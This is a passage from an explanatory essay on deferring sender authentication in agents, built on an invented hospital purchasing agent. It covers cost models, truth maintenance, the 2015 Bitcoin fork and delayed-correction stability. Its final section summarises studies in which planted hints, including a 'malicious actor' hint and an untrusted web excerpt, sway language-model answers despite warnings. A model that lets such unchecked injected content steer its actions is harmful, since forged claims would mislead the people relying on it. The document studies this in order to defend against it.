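The lazy agent can save certificates too, but it has fewer chances to reuse them. If the 200 claims it needs come from 100 suppliers, it spends 1 second on storage, 0.4 on signatures, 4.8 on certificates and 20 on the extra work of late checks, for a total of 26.2 seconds.

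Suppliers can reduce checking time further by signing messages in bundles. If each of the 200 suppliers sends its day's messages as one signed list, the eager agent needs only 200 full checks, which take 10 seconds even without a cache. If the claims that the lazy agent needs are spread across 100 of those lists, it runs 100 late checks. Each takes three times as long as an eager check, so the lazy agent spends 15 seconds on checks, plus 1 second on storage.

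| Invented case | Eager, seconds a day | Lazy, seconds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each message | 500 | 31 |
| Saved certificates | 29.6 | 26.2 |
| One signed list per supplier | 10 | 16 |

With cached certificates, deferral saves only 3.4 seconds a day. If the hospital still loses 1,000 seconds to each successful forgery, it breaks even at one forgery every 294 days, compared with one every two days in the basic model. Before deferring checks, a designer should therefore measure how long eager checking takes with a good cache.

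Caching certificates saves less when checking signatures takes most of the computation. Jin and Papadimitratos point out that a car can skip a certificate it has already verified but still has to check the signature on every new message, so caching helps little when messages arrive at a high rate. Their system lets one signature check cover several messages. Each car's broadcasts include short fingerprints of messages it has already verified. A neighbour that verifies one such broadcast can accept the matching messages in its own queue. The same check can also confirm earlier messages from the car that sent the broadcast.

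A dishonest car could vouch for forgeries, so the receiving car checks the signatures on a random sample of the messages that others have vouched for and compares different cars' reports about the same message. The hospital would face a similar problem if it relied on another hospital's checks.

Saved results also go out of date. If the manufacturer revokes its key at noon, an agent that saved the certificate that morning will keep accepting the thief's messages until the next day. It can refresh its cache more often, but each refresh adds to the work of eager checking.

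### Who has to wait

An eager agent can do its 500 seconds of checking in the background, while nobody is waiting for an answer. Most of the lazy agent's 31 seconds come when somebody wants to place an order. To allow for this, multiply the cost of each late check by a weight w, which represents how much worse a second of waiting is than a second of background work:

> s + w × r(c + d)

With the original figures, the two methods are equal when 0.1 + 3w = 50, so w is about 17. A buyer's time is easily worth more than 17 times as much as a computer's. Few buyers would notice a delay of 150 ms, but they would notice the wait if the manufacturer's server was down, or if the agent needed someone at the manufacturer to confirm the notice on a Friday evening.

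*Lazy verification in fault-tolerant distributed storage systems* (Abd-El-Malek, Ganger and colleagues, 2005) measures how much waiting a system can avoid by moving checks to a quieter time. The system stores data across several servers and has to keep it consistent even if some clients or servers are malicious. The check establishes that a client has written its data correctly, not who the client is. The servers can run it during every write, while the client waits, or postpone it.

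Deferring verification let the servers check several writes together, use idle time and leave the work to only some servers. When the workload had idle periods, the servers could verify writes without slowing reads or writes. Without idle periods, the lazy system still achieved four times the write bandwidth of one that verified during each write, because it spread the work of verification over many versions of the data.

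Once the number of unverified objects reaches a set limit, the servers start checking them, even if the servers are busy. This bounds how many bad writes a malicious client can leave in the system, but a flood of writes can force the servers to do their checks when they are busy.

A purchasing agent could use its idle time in a similar way. Overnight, it might check only the day's claims about products that the hospital regularly buys. If there were 1,000 of these and each took as long as an early check, the agent would finish in 50 seconds, and most orders the next day would go through without waiting. It would check the other 9,000 claims only if a decision depended on them.

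Deferral could also save work on claims that later ones replace. If the manufacturer sends a new price list every Monday, an agent that orders once a month needs to check only the latest list. The agent shouldn't delete the older lists until that check succeeds, because a forged list could otherwise displace a genuine one.

Waiting can even reduce the work each check takes, which makes d negative. *GlassDB* (2022) describes a database that lets clients verify that it has stored their data correctly. A client can verify a transaction within a time window instead of immediately, so the server can produce proofs for many transactions in one batch. The operator can choose how much delay to accept in exchange for larger batches, and a delay of zero gives immediate verification.

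Some storage systems defer work without letting anyone rely on unchecked data. *Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley et al., 2025) proposes a system that can defer part of the integrity work for disk writes while still guaranteeing the integrity of reads. In the cost model, this corresponds to keeping h at zero. That is easier in storage, where software can intercept every read, than in an agent, which may not notice every way a claim affects its reasoning.

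Better protocols can also make deferral less valuable. Ganger and Reiter, who both worked on lazy verification, later worked with Hendricks on a different way to protect stored data from malicious clients and servers. *Low-Overhead Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Storage* describes their protocol as nearly as efficient as those that tolerate only crashes. It is designed for the common case in which faults are rare and clients seldom access the same data at once.

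### Spending the savings on stronger checks

A lazy agent can use some of the time it saves to check the important claims more thoroughly. In the hospital example, it could spend about 2,400 ms on the main part of each late check, 48 times as long as an eager check takes, before its total checking time reached 500 seconds a day. That would be enough time for several independent checks of the same notice.

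Saideh, Jamont and Vercouter (2025), in *Trust-Based Multi-Agent Authentication Decision Process for the Internet of Things*, tested a system that lets small devices with limited energy decide whom to authenticate and how strongly. A device can read a message before authenticating its sender, but it decides soon afterwards and doesn't keep unchecked claims for weeks.

The device first checks how much it trusts the claimed sender. If that trust is very low, it skips authentication, because it wouldn't believe the message even if it were genuine. If it is uncertain about the sender, it applies a medium-strength check or relies on messages sent under trusted names instead. When several of those messages cover the same thing, it authenticates all of them if they disagree and only some if they agree.

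The device then chooses a combination of authentication methods by balancing the chance of accepting an impostor against the energy cost. The weight on security is:

> w = min(M, a × trust + b × criticality), with a + b = 1

Here, criticality measures how much the information matters, and M is an upper limit on the weight. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to saving energy. The device therefore uses stronger authentication for senders it trusts more. This makes sense because an impostor gains most by using a trusted name. The hospital should likewise check a withdrawal notice in the manufacturer's name more carefully than one from a firm whose claims it would ignore.

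In a simulation, three agents had to find their way across a map with the help of ten guides, six of which were malicious. Each of the three used a different method of authentication, choosing from eight invented techniques that varied in energy cost and in how often they accepted impostors. Over 200 rounds, attackers made 400 attempts to impersonate trusted guides:

| Method | Successful attacks | Average steps to the destination |
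|---|---|---|
| Same two techniques for every sender | 17 | 27 |
| Techniques chosen by criticality | 14 | 25 |
| Techniques chosen by trust and criticality | 9 | 22 |

The shortest possible route took 20 steps. The method that used trust also needed 37% less energy than the fixed method and 19% less than the one that used only criticality. These results suggest that a system can save energy without becoming easier to deceive. But they come from one simulation, and the differences between 9, 14 and 17 successes are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

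For the rule on agreeing reports, Saideh and colleagues assume that a whole group of trusted senders is very unlikely to be compromised while giving consistent information. Before authentication, however, the device has only messages with trusted names on them, and one forger can write five matching messages under five names. Saideh and colleagues propose testing the system against coordinated impersonation. Until those tests are done, an agent shouldn't treat agreement among unchecked messages as strong evidence.

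Their figures also show that checks can accept impostors, as the invented techniques did between 2% and 15% of the time. The hospital model leaves out this error, which affects eager and lazy agents alike if both use the same check. A lazy agent that uses what it saves to run a stronger check could accept fewer forgeries than an eager one, provided its trigger works.

### Checking the claim instead of the sender

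An agent may not need to know who sent a claim if it can check whether the claim is true. When the pump order comes up, the hospital's agent could look up the P7 in the manufacturer's online catalogue. If a lookup took 20 ms instead of the 150 ms for a late identity check, and the agent could use one for every claim it needed, its daily total would fall from 31 seconds to 5. The lookup would also show whether the pump is on sale now, which a month-old signature can't show.

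The agent still needs to confirm that the catalogue belongs to the manufacturer, but it can do that through the live connection to the website. It doesn't need the certificate for the key that signed the old notice or a record of when the notice arrived.

Muhammad (2024) tried a version of this for cars, comparing the position a car reports with physical characteristics of its radio signal. The comparison can reveal a false position, and the receiver uses it with other information to decide which messages to verify with the TESLA protocol. In experiments, verifying only a selected minority of messages reduced authentication delay by 85%, but Muhammad acknowledges that shorter delays bring a greater risk of accepting fake messages.

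*PV+TESLA* (2025), a journal article on the same method, also reports the 85% reduction in simulations and says that the signal test made the system more resistant to impersonation. The two findings are compatible because skipping checks increases the risk of accepting a fake, but the signal test removes some of that risk by catching messages whose contents don't fit what the receiver can measure.

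If the catalogue shows that the P7 is still on sale, the agent knows not to act on the notice, but it doesn't know whether the notice was forged, because the manufacturer may have sent it and then changed its mind. By checking the sender's identity, the agent would learn whether to suspect other messages that came by the same route, so the check may be worth running even after the order no longer depends on the result.

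Some claims can't be checked this way. If firm Y promises to deliver a pump by Friday at a fixed price, the agent can't use a catalogue to confirm the promise, because it binds Y only if Y made it. The same is true of a patient's consent or a manager's approval of a purchase. The agent has to authenticate the sender of such a claim, or ask the person or firm to repeat the commitment over a connection the agent can authenticate.

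## Withdrawing conclusions when a late check fails

Suppose message 417, the notice in M's name that withdraws the P7 pump, turns out to be a forgery. The hospital's agent checks senders only before it acts, so it has had a month to draw conclusions from the notice. Some of its plans now depend on a claim it has no reason to accept.

Doyle's *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (1983) examines this kind of reasoning, which he calls jumping to conclusions. An agent that has to act before it knows enough may do better to take a position and risk error than to take none. Doyle adds that such an agent commits itself to correcting its mistakes when it discovers them. The hospital's agent therefore has to find every conclusion it drew from the notice and withdraw those that have no other support.

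### Doyle's system: every belief keeps its reasons

A truth maintenance system, or TMS, is the part of an agent that records how the agent reached each conclusion. Doyle designed an early one in the 1970s. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's design before proposing a different one. The rest of the agent draws inferences and passes each one to the TMS, which works out what the agent should currently believe. The TMS treats every statement as a bare symbol, so it doesn't need information about the statement's subject.

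Each recorded inference is a justification with two lists of statements, an "inlist" and an "outlist". A justification is valid if the agent believes everything on the inlist and nothing on the outlist. A statement is "in", meaning believed, if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" otherwise.

In this invented network, the pump notice supports three plans:

| Statement | Justification |
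|---|---|
| M has withdrawn the P7 | Message 417 is authentic, and the hospital trusts M on its own catalogue |
| Plan: buy a Q3 next time | M has withdrawn the P7 |
| Plan: raise the pump budget | The hospital plans to buy a Q3, and firm Y's price list, message 608, is authentic |
| Plan: stock up on P7 batteries | Either M has withdrawn the P7, or the engineer's report of failing batteries, message 455, is authentic |

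When the check on message 417 fails, the agent can update the network in three steps:

1. Mark "message 417 is authentic" as out.
2. Provisionally mark as out every statement that depends on it, directly or through other statements.
3. Bring back any statement that has a justification with all its premises in, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step removes the withdrawal and all three plans. The third step restores the battery plan because the engineer's report still supports it. Nothing restores the Q3 plan, and the budget plan stays out with it, even though firm Y's price list is still accepted.

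Checking only whether each statement still has a valid justification would be quicker, but it fails when conclusions support each other. Suppose the agent had also concluded that it should plan to buy a Q3 because the budget now allows for one. The planned purchase and the budget would then justify each other, and the agent would keep both even after it withdrew the notice. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring well-founded support, which means that a chain of reasons has to start outside the loop.

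Because justifications can have outlists, withdrawing one belief can restore another. For example, the agent assumes by default that the pumps in its catalogue are on sale. For the P7, the justification has "the P7 is in the catalogue" on its inlist and "M has withdrawn the P7" on its outlist. The notice made this justification invalid, and the failed check makes it valid again.

Some combinations of this kind never reach a stable conclusion. Suppose a pump is available unless someone has reserved it, and the stores program reserves whatever is available. If the pump is available, the program reserves it, which makes it unavailable and removes the reason for the reservation. De Kleer notes that such loops can keep the system computing forever, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

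The agent should keep statements that are out, along with their justifications. If M telephones the next day and confirms that it really has withdrawn the P7, the agent adds the call as a new justification and restores the Q3 and budget plans without repeating its reasoning. De Kleer points out that the saved reasoning may be incomplete. If the retraction interrupted the agent before it had worked out the cost of training staff on the Q3, it has no record of that cost to restore. The agent must then notice that its earlier reasoning was incomplete, or run all of it again.

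### De Kleer's system: every belief carries its assumptions

To find out what a belief ultimately depends on, an agent using Doyle's system has to trace the justifications back. De Kleer's version stores the answer with the belief. Let A be the assumption that message 417 is authentic, B the same assumption about firm Y's price list, and C the same about the engineer's report. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment, and gives each statement a label that lists the environments from which it follows:

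| Statement | Label before the check | Label after message 417 fails |
|---|---|---|
| M has withdrawn the P7 | {A} | none |
| Plan: buy a Q3 next time | {A} | none |
| Plan: raise the pump budget | {A, B} | none |
| Plan: stock up on P7 batteries | {A}, {C} | {C} |

The agent records {A} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all hold, and deletes every environment that contains A. The budget's label already includes A, so the agent doesn't have to follow the chain from the notice to the purchase to the budget.

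DeCoste (1991) lists four properties that a label must have. It must be consistent, meaning none of its environments is a nogood, and sound, meaning the statement follows from each environment. It must be complete, meaning every consistent set of assumptions that implies the statement contains one of the listed environments. It must also be minimal, meaning no listed environment contains another. For instance, if the agent verifies the engineer's report, the battery plan no longer needs any assumption, so {A} is superfluous and disappears from the plan's label.

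Labels also let the agent see which conclusions it would lose if a check failed, before running the check. To find out what would remain if 417 were forged and the other two messages were genuine, the agent looks for statements with an environment inside the set {B, C}. The battery plan has one, {C}, but the budget plan has none. This comparison is harder in Doyle's system because it holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer says the only direct way to change an assumption in such a system is to introduce a contradiction, which the agent can't later remove.

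A nogood is also permanent, so the agent should record one only when the check shows that the claimed sender did not send the message, not when the agent couldn't complete the check.

Labels can become very large. With n assumptions there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> environments, and a single label can hold many of them. Suppose an order needs ten parts, and two unchecked messages from different firms offer each part. "The hospital can fill the order" then follows from 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different environments. De Kleer says that his system suits tasks that need many solutions, and that making it look for fewer takes extra work. A purchasing agent with thousands of stored claims and one current plan is probably better off with Doyle's version. Labels would be worth using for a large purchase that depends on a few unchecked notices.

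### A forged sender is not a false claim

De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation. A TMS can store "M has withdrawn the P7" and "M has not withdrawn the P7" as separate statements, which gives four combinations:

| "M has withdrawn it" | "M has not withdrawn it" | The agent's position |
|---|---|---|
| in | out | It believes in the withdrawal |
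| out | out | It has no opinion |
| out | in | It believes M still sells the pump |
| in | in | It has a contradiction to resolve |

When an identity check fails, the agent moves from the first row to the second. It moves to the third only if something else supports the negation, such as the assumption about catalogue pumps or a genuine price list from M.

Discovering the forgery may be evidence about whether M still sells the P7, depending on when forgers tend to send such notices. To use invented figures, suppose the hospital thought there was a 10% chance of a withdrawal before any message came. If forgers are equally likely to send a withdrawal notice either way, discovering the forgery leaves the chance at 10%. If they are twice as likely to send one when the pump is still on sale, the chance falls to about 5%. If they are twice as likely to send one when M really is withdrawing the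 pump, perhaps because a rival hears of withdrawals early and exploits them, the chance rises to about 18%. The agent rarely knows enough about forgers to tell which case applies, so the sensible default is to draw no conclusion from the forgery about whether M still sells the P7.

An agent that assumes a forged claim must be false is also easy for attackers to exploit. A dealer with a warehouse of discontinued P7s could send the hospital a clumsily forged notice of the withdrawal in M's name. The notice is true, but the check fails, so the agent concludes that M still makes the pump and buys one from the dealer.

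A related mistake is to retract the claim when only one of the messages supporting it has failed authentication. Suppose M's genuine notice arrived as message 411 and a forger then sent a bad copy as 417. If the agent deletes "M has withdrawn the P7" when 417 fails, it loses what it learned from 411. The agent should remove the justification that came from 417 and let the TMS determine whether the claim still has support.

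### Reasoning on while the answer is on its way

So far the agent has waited for the result of a check before continuing, but it can also guess the result and carry on. Satoh, Inoue and colleagues (2000) proposed this in *Speculative Computation by Abduction under Incomplete Communication Environments*, for agents whose questions to one another may get lost or go unanswered for a long time. The agent adopts a default answer and reasons from it. When the real answer arrives, the agent continues from where it is if the answer is consistent with the default. Otherwise, it has to revise the work that relied on the default.

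In *Speculative Computation and Abduction for an Autonomous Agent*, Satoh (2005) points out that this differs from ordinary default reasoning because the real value can arrive during the computation, and the agent revises as it goes. Later versions of the method also covered chains of agents, in which an agent can revise an answer it has already returned.

The questions in this research are about facts, but the same approach would work for "did M send message 417?" Suppose M takes ten minutes to reply, and planning the order also takes ten minutes. An agent that waits for the reply before planning needs twenty minutes. One that assumes the notice is genuine and plans while it waits needs ten minutes if it is right and twenty if it has to start again. If 99% of such notices are genuine, it needs 10.1 minutes on average. The saving shrinks as forgeries become more common, and when half the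 notices are forged the average is fifteen minutes.

Speculative computation saves waiting time because the agent sends its question at once and works while it waits for the answer. With lazy authentication, the agent delays the question and never has to send it if the claim never matters. An agent can combine the two by leaving the notice unchecked for a month, then asking M about it when the pump order comes up and drafting the order while it waits. This is safe as long as the agent only drafts the order, because it can discard a draft.

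### What the agent can't take back

Once the agent has sent the order to firm Y, marking the purchase plan as out has no effect on Y. The agent can send a cancellation, but Y may refuse it, charge for it or have already shipped the pump. A TMS still helps if the agent records its actions in the network alongside its beliefs, because the TMS can list the orders to cancel and the people to warn when the check fails. These repairs are new actions that may cost money or fail, so the agent does better to hold back some actions until the check has succeeded.

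Claims that the agent has repeated to others are harder to withdraw. Suppose the hospital told three other hospitals about the P7, each of them told three more the next day, and so on. After four days, 120 hospitals have heard the claim. When the first hospital discovers the forgery, it sends a withdrawal along the same route. Suppose also that each receiving agent has a four-in-five chance of having recorded where the claim came from and whom it told. Without those records, it can neither find the claim in its memory nor pass the withdrawal on. On average, the withdrawal then corrects 80% of the first three hospitals, 64% of the next nine, 51% of the next 27 and 41% of the last 81. In total, it corrects about 55 of the 120 hospitals, fewer than half, even though most agents keep good provenance records.

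One of those hospitals may also tell the first that M has withdrawn the P7. The first hospital's agent may then record this as independent support and keep the claim after 417 fails. This is the same kind of loop as the one between the purchase and the budget, but it runs through two agents, and neither agent's TMS records all of it. Agents could prevent this by sending each claim's label with the claim. The first hospital's agent would then see that the other hospital's report rests on assumption A, and drop it with everything else that rests on A.

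A withdrawal needs an identity check, as an "untell" message does in Jason. A forged withdrawal here could erase a genuine claim from many agents at once.

### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Computers in the Bitcoin network once had to withdraw conclusions on a large scale after failing to check the validity of data, rather than the identity of its sender. Bitcoin records payments in blocks, each of which refers to the one before it. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, and earn income only if the network accepts it. If a block breaks the rules, that block and every block built on it are invalid.

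In *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, a message to other Bitcoin developers, Nolan (2015) quotes Peter Todd's explanation that miners can often get a block's header, a short summary of the block, seconds or tens of seconds before they can fetch and validate the whole block. A miner that starts on the next block straight away gains that time but assumes that the block is valid. The assumption is usually right, because a miner that produces an invalid block loses the income from it.

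In 2015 the network was adopting a stricter rule about the format of signatures. The rule would take full effect once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks came from miners whose software signalled support for it, which happened early on 4 July. Soon afterwards, a small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block. This was expected, and the upgraded miners should have rejected the block. But miners with roughly half of the network's mining power, who had signalled that they would enforce the new rule, were building on blocks without fully validating them, and they built on this one.

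The invalid branch grew to six blocks and lasted 100 minutes, from 02:10 to 03:50. The network discarded it. A second invalid branch, on 5 July, reached three blocks. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* attributes both to miners who did not properly validate blocks before mining on top of them. The miners did this to save a few seconds per block.

Retraction was easy inside the system because every block names its predecessor, so the blocks form a complete record of what depends on what. Software that fully validated blocks never accepted the invalid branch. The losses were outside that record. Large miners lost more than $50,000 in income. Simpler wallet programs, which assumed that blocks were valid, showed payments as confirmed when they weren't, and a shop that had handed over goods for such a payment could not have recovered them by switching to the right branch. Users of those wallets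 had to wait for 30 more confirmations than usual.

The bet also failed because each miner relied on the others to check. The more miners did so, the less reliable their signals of support became, and no miner could have seen this from its own history. Hospitals that accept one another's unchecked claims would be in the same position.

### When corrections come too late to help

In the cases discussed so far, a late correction has been better than none. But in a system that continually corrects itself, delay can make corrections harmful.

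Take one agent whose estimate of a price is wrong by an amount e. A checker measures the error and the agent corrects for it at rate k, but each measurement takes T minutes to arrive, so the agent is always responding to the error of T minutes ago:

> de/dt = −k × e(t − T)

The error dies out only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. If the error swings steadily as cos(ωt), it changes at the rate −ω cos(ωt − π/2), while the delayed correction is −k cos(ωt − ωT). The shortest delay at which the two are equal has ω = k and ωT = π/2, so kT = π/2. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late and is strongest as the error passes through zero. The swings shrink if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer.

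Here are two cases with k = 0.5 per minute, for an estimate that has been $10 too high for some time when the corrections begin:

| | Delay of 2 minutes, kT = 1 | Delay of 4 minutes, kT = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First low point | $5 too low, after 4 minutes | $15 too low, after 6 minutes |
| Next high point | About $2.40 too high | About $20.80 too high |
| Afterwards | Settles | Swings ever more widely |

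Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies the same effect in a network of agents built on large language models (LLMs). The paper is about checking facts, not senders. Each agent's belief about a claim is a single number, and e<sub>t</sub> lists the agents' errors in round t:

> e<sub>t+1</sub> = (I − ηL<sub>g</sub>) e<sub>t</sub> − ηκ e<sub>t−δ</sub> + ηg

The first term moves each agent towards its neighbours. The matrix L<sub>g</sub> describes who influences whom, and η sets the size of a step. A few agents, the correctors, stay fixed at the truth. The second term is verification, which has strength κ and responds to the errors from δ rounds ago. The last term, g, is a constant push from faulty agents.

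Itkin splits the network's error into separate patterns, each of which behaves like a single agent. Leaving aside the constant push, each pattern x follows:

> x<sub>t+1</sub> = a x<sub>t</sub> − β x<sub>t−δ</sub>, with β = ηκ

Here a is the share of the error that would remain after one round of discussion alone. When a lies between 0 and 1, the pattern dies out only if the dose of verification, β, stays below a ceiling. The ceiling is lowest for errors that discussion hardly reduces. As a approaches 1, it approaches 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2)):

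| Delay in rounds, δ | Highest stable dose, a close to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

For long delays, the ceiling is close to π / (2δ + 1), which is the kT rule with half a round added to the delay. If the agents' messages to one another are also late by the same number of rounds, a single ceiling applies to the sum of the strengths of discussion and verification, so discussion alone can cause growing swings.

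Even when the system is stable, the agents can still be wrong. While faulty agents keep pushing, each pattern settles at an error proportional to the push divided by μ + κ, where μ is how strongly discussion pulls that pattern back. Stronger verification reduces this error but brings the dose closer to its ceiling. Removing the push reduces the error without that drawback, so it helps to find the forged claim at its source.

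Itkin also studies where to place a limited number of correctors. In a network of three groups of five agents joined by bridges, choosing eight correctors one at a time for their effect on the whole network reduced a measure of error from 9.1 to 2.3. Choosing at random reduced it to 2.5, while choosing the best-connected agents did worse, reducing it only to 2.9. The measure is a mathematical proxy, and Itkin has not tried the method on language models.

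### What the experiments support

In a simulated network of ten agents, with a limit on how hard the verifier could push, swings began at 1.017 times the predicted dose for delays of one, two and three rounds. Itkin tested doses about 0.03 apart on that scale, so the test could not have found a closer match to the prediction.

With real language models, the clearest result comes from an artificial set-up. Groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numeric questions, while an outside program that knew the answers calculated a correction and the prompt told the agents to follow it. The correction was applied at a dose of 0.5, which is stable without a delay but well above the stability ceiling of 0.285 for a five-round delay. For Qwen3.6-35B, the error varied 4.8 times as much with the delay as without it, and the estimates overshot the truth in both directions in 96% of runs with the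 delay and in none without it. Five of the six models tested showed a clear increase in variability. This shows that agents will pass on a delayed correction designed by someone else, but not that they correct themselves by the same rule during ordinary fact-checking.

Itkin's larger test of ordinary fact-checking, in September 2026, was inconclusive. Three agents answered 400 questions alongside four fixed sources of wrong answers, and a verifier commented either on the agents' latest answers or on those from five rounds earlier. On one set of questions, 11.8% of responses were wrong without the delay and 11.1% with it. On the other set, 7.8% were wrong in both cases. The agents also declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the delay made their errors vary more or less.

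The paper's first version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), appeared in June and claimed more than the September revision. It reported that experiments confirmed the predicted swings, that matching delays were the worst case, and that the effect disappears when agents answer factual questions from evidence. The revision gives a counterexample to the claim about matching delays and drops the claim about factual questions. Itkin also found that the program had mislabelled the delays in the older experiments, so a delay recorded as six rounds was really five.

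The mathematics assumes that influence between agents is equal in both directions and that every correction is proportional to the error. Retracting a forged notice doesn't fit the second assumption, because the agent removes one justification, once, and has no reason to overshoot. An agent that responds to a forgery by believing the opposite does overshoot, but in a single jump that the stability condition doesn't describe.

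The model also leaves out provenance, which an agent needs to retract a claim. An agent that stores only a number can't remove one message's contribution to it, and has to wait for further corrections to push the number back. The June version cites Xie and colleagues, who found that one planted error could spread through most of the multi-agent frameworks they tested unless the agents tracked where claims came from.

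The stability condition does apply to settings that an agent keeps adjusting in response to late identity checks. Suppose the hospital tightens or loosens the filter on its supplier network according to the share of forgeries its checks find. If it checks messages a month after they arrive, it is always adjusting the filter for last month's forgeries. Correcting at a rate of 2 per month gives kT = 2, which is too fast. The hospital would keep tightening the filter after the forgeries had stopped, begin to block genuine suppliers, and then loosen it too far. At a rate of 1 per month, the linear model settles.

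The share of forgeries can't fall below zero, which limits how far it can swing downward but doesn't necessarily end the swings. In one of Itkin's examples, an error that can't be negative gets a constant push each round and a correction that arrives one round late. The error runs through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats. The hospital could avoid the problem by checking a small random sample of messages on arrival and adjusting the filter from those results alone. It could still leave the other messages unchecked until they mattered.

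## How unchecked claims influence language-model agents

To withdraw a forged notice, an agent has to know which of its conclusions depend on that notice. A proof search lists the claims that support a conclusion, and a truth maintenance system keeps that list up to date. An agent built on a large language model usually has neither. The model generates its output from all the text it is given, called its context. The context may include the hospital's instructions, the day's messages, notes from the agent's memory and the agent's own earlier output.

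If message 417 is in the context when the agent plans a pump order, the notice can change the plan before anyone checks who sent it. In Jason, a plan that queries `withdrawn(p7)[checked]` fails until the agent has added the `checked` annotation, but a language model has no such barrier. The programmer can write "unverified" next to the notice, but the model reads that label as more text and may or may not rely on the notice less because of it.

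The agent also can't list the text it used. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but hints can change an answer without appearing in that reasoning, as Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues note in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). Making the decision once with the notice and once without it wouldn't show whether the notice mattered, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the agent chooses the Q3 about half the time, it would take roughly 200 runs with the notice and 200 without to tell a shift of 10 percentage points from chance. Few hospitals would pay for that many runs on every order. Researchers do run such comparisons, and their experiments show how much a source label matters.

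### How much a source label changes the answer

Guo and colleagues gave small language models four-option exam questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", choosing X without regard to whether it was correct. They tested two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 800 questions each. They ran every question 500 times without a hint, 500 times with each ordinary hint, and 200 times with a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

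They measured the effect in log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). On average, a hint shifted the log-odds of X by a similar amount whether the model had first given X a 10% chance or a 90% chance. The last column below applies each average shift to an answer that starts at 25%:

| Source of the hint | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma | A 25% answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor | 3.86 | 3.42 | 94% (Qwen), 91% (Gemma) |
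| My dog | 2.40 | 2.08 | 79%, 73% |
| A malicious actor | 0.44 | 0.44 | 34%, 34% |

The models did respond to the source, but a dog's opinion should have had no effect, and a hint from someone trying to mislead them should not have made X more likely.

A further test compared the models with an exact standard. Guo and colleagues told them that a predictor was right with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong answers. If X is correct, this predictor names it with probability r. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r) / 3. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of X should therefore change by:

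> log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25% the predictor is only guessing, so the change should be zero. Yet on 200 questions per model, Qwen's rate of choosing X rose from 49% to 85%, and Gemma's from 49% to 72%. When the prompt said that the predictor was never right, which rules out X, Qwen still chose X 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

Both models moved away from X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X. They could follow a plain denial, but not one they had to infer from the source's record. An "unverified" label requires a similar inference, since it describes the source and the model must still work out how much to trust the claim.

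Guo and colleagues also placed the hint in a mock web excerpt and, in one version, warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it shouldn't rely on the suggested answer. The warning roughly halved the effect. For the professor's hint, the shift fell from 3.7 to 1.7 in Qwen and from 3.6 to 2.1 in Gemma. A shift of 1.7 would still raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 65%.

One possible cause is training that rewards a model for following hints. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model on made-up questions with one informative source and one useless source, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the useless source too. They don't claim that this explains the behaviour of the real models. Those models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether much larger ones respond to hints in the same way.

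Guo and colleagues found that the malicious hint tended to have a large effect on the same questions as a harmless hint. Among questions where X was wrong, they picked the one-fifth on which Qwen responded most to a friend's hint. The malicious hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points on those questions, compared with 6 on a similar random selection. Trying harmless hints on an agent's usual decisions might therefore show the hospital where an unchecked claim would do the most damage.

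### Larger models and named sources

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a milder label on 15 set-ups that included the commercial models gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a statement about it was to be true. It then made a separate estimate with one extra piece of information, which Jhang presented either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said".

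Information presented as learned shifted estimates of how likely a statement was by 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. Presenting it with the words "someone said" reduced the shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups and made no clear difference in the other two. With gpt-6.1-sol, the shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, so hearsay had nearly 80% of the effect of information presented as learned. The reduction for this model was 2.6 points when the information made the statement more likely and 8.2 points when it made the statement less likely.

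The test doesn't define a correct size for these discounts, so Jhang doesn't call them too small. People also believe much of what they hear. But adding the words "someone said" to a claim won't stop it from influencing an agent before the system checks who sent it.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that the names of real sources had even less influence, based on nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, up to GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each model for a number, told it that a news site gave another figure, and asked again, using 132 real sites with known reliability ratings. When two sites made equally distorted claims about the same question, the more reliable one moved the model's answer further only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity affected answers about twice as much as its reliability,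 but both effects were small.

The models did not fully use the information they had about the sites. When prompted to rate each site before answering again, they gave ratings that correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41), but the size of their updates correlated only 0.46 with their own ratings. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

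Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the models were treating the claims as hearsay from the user. They told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that a web search had verified that the site gave the figure, but the models remained about as insensitive to reliability as before. A "sender checked" label would give a purchasing agent similar information, so the hospital can't assume that the model will weigh each supplier's claims correctly just because the supplier's name has been authenticated.

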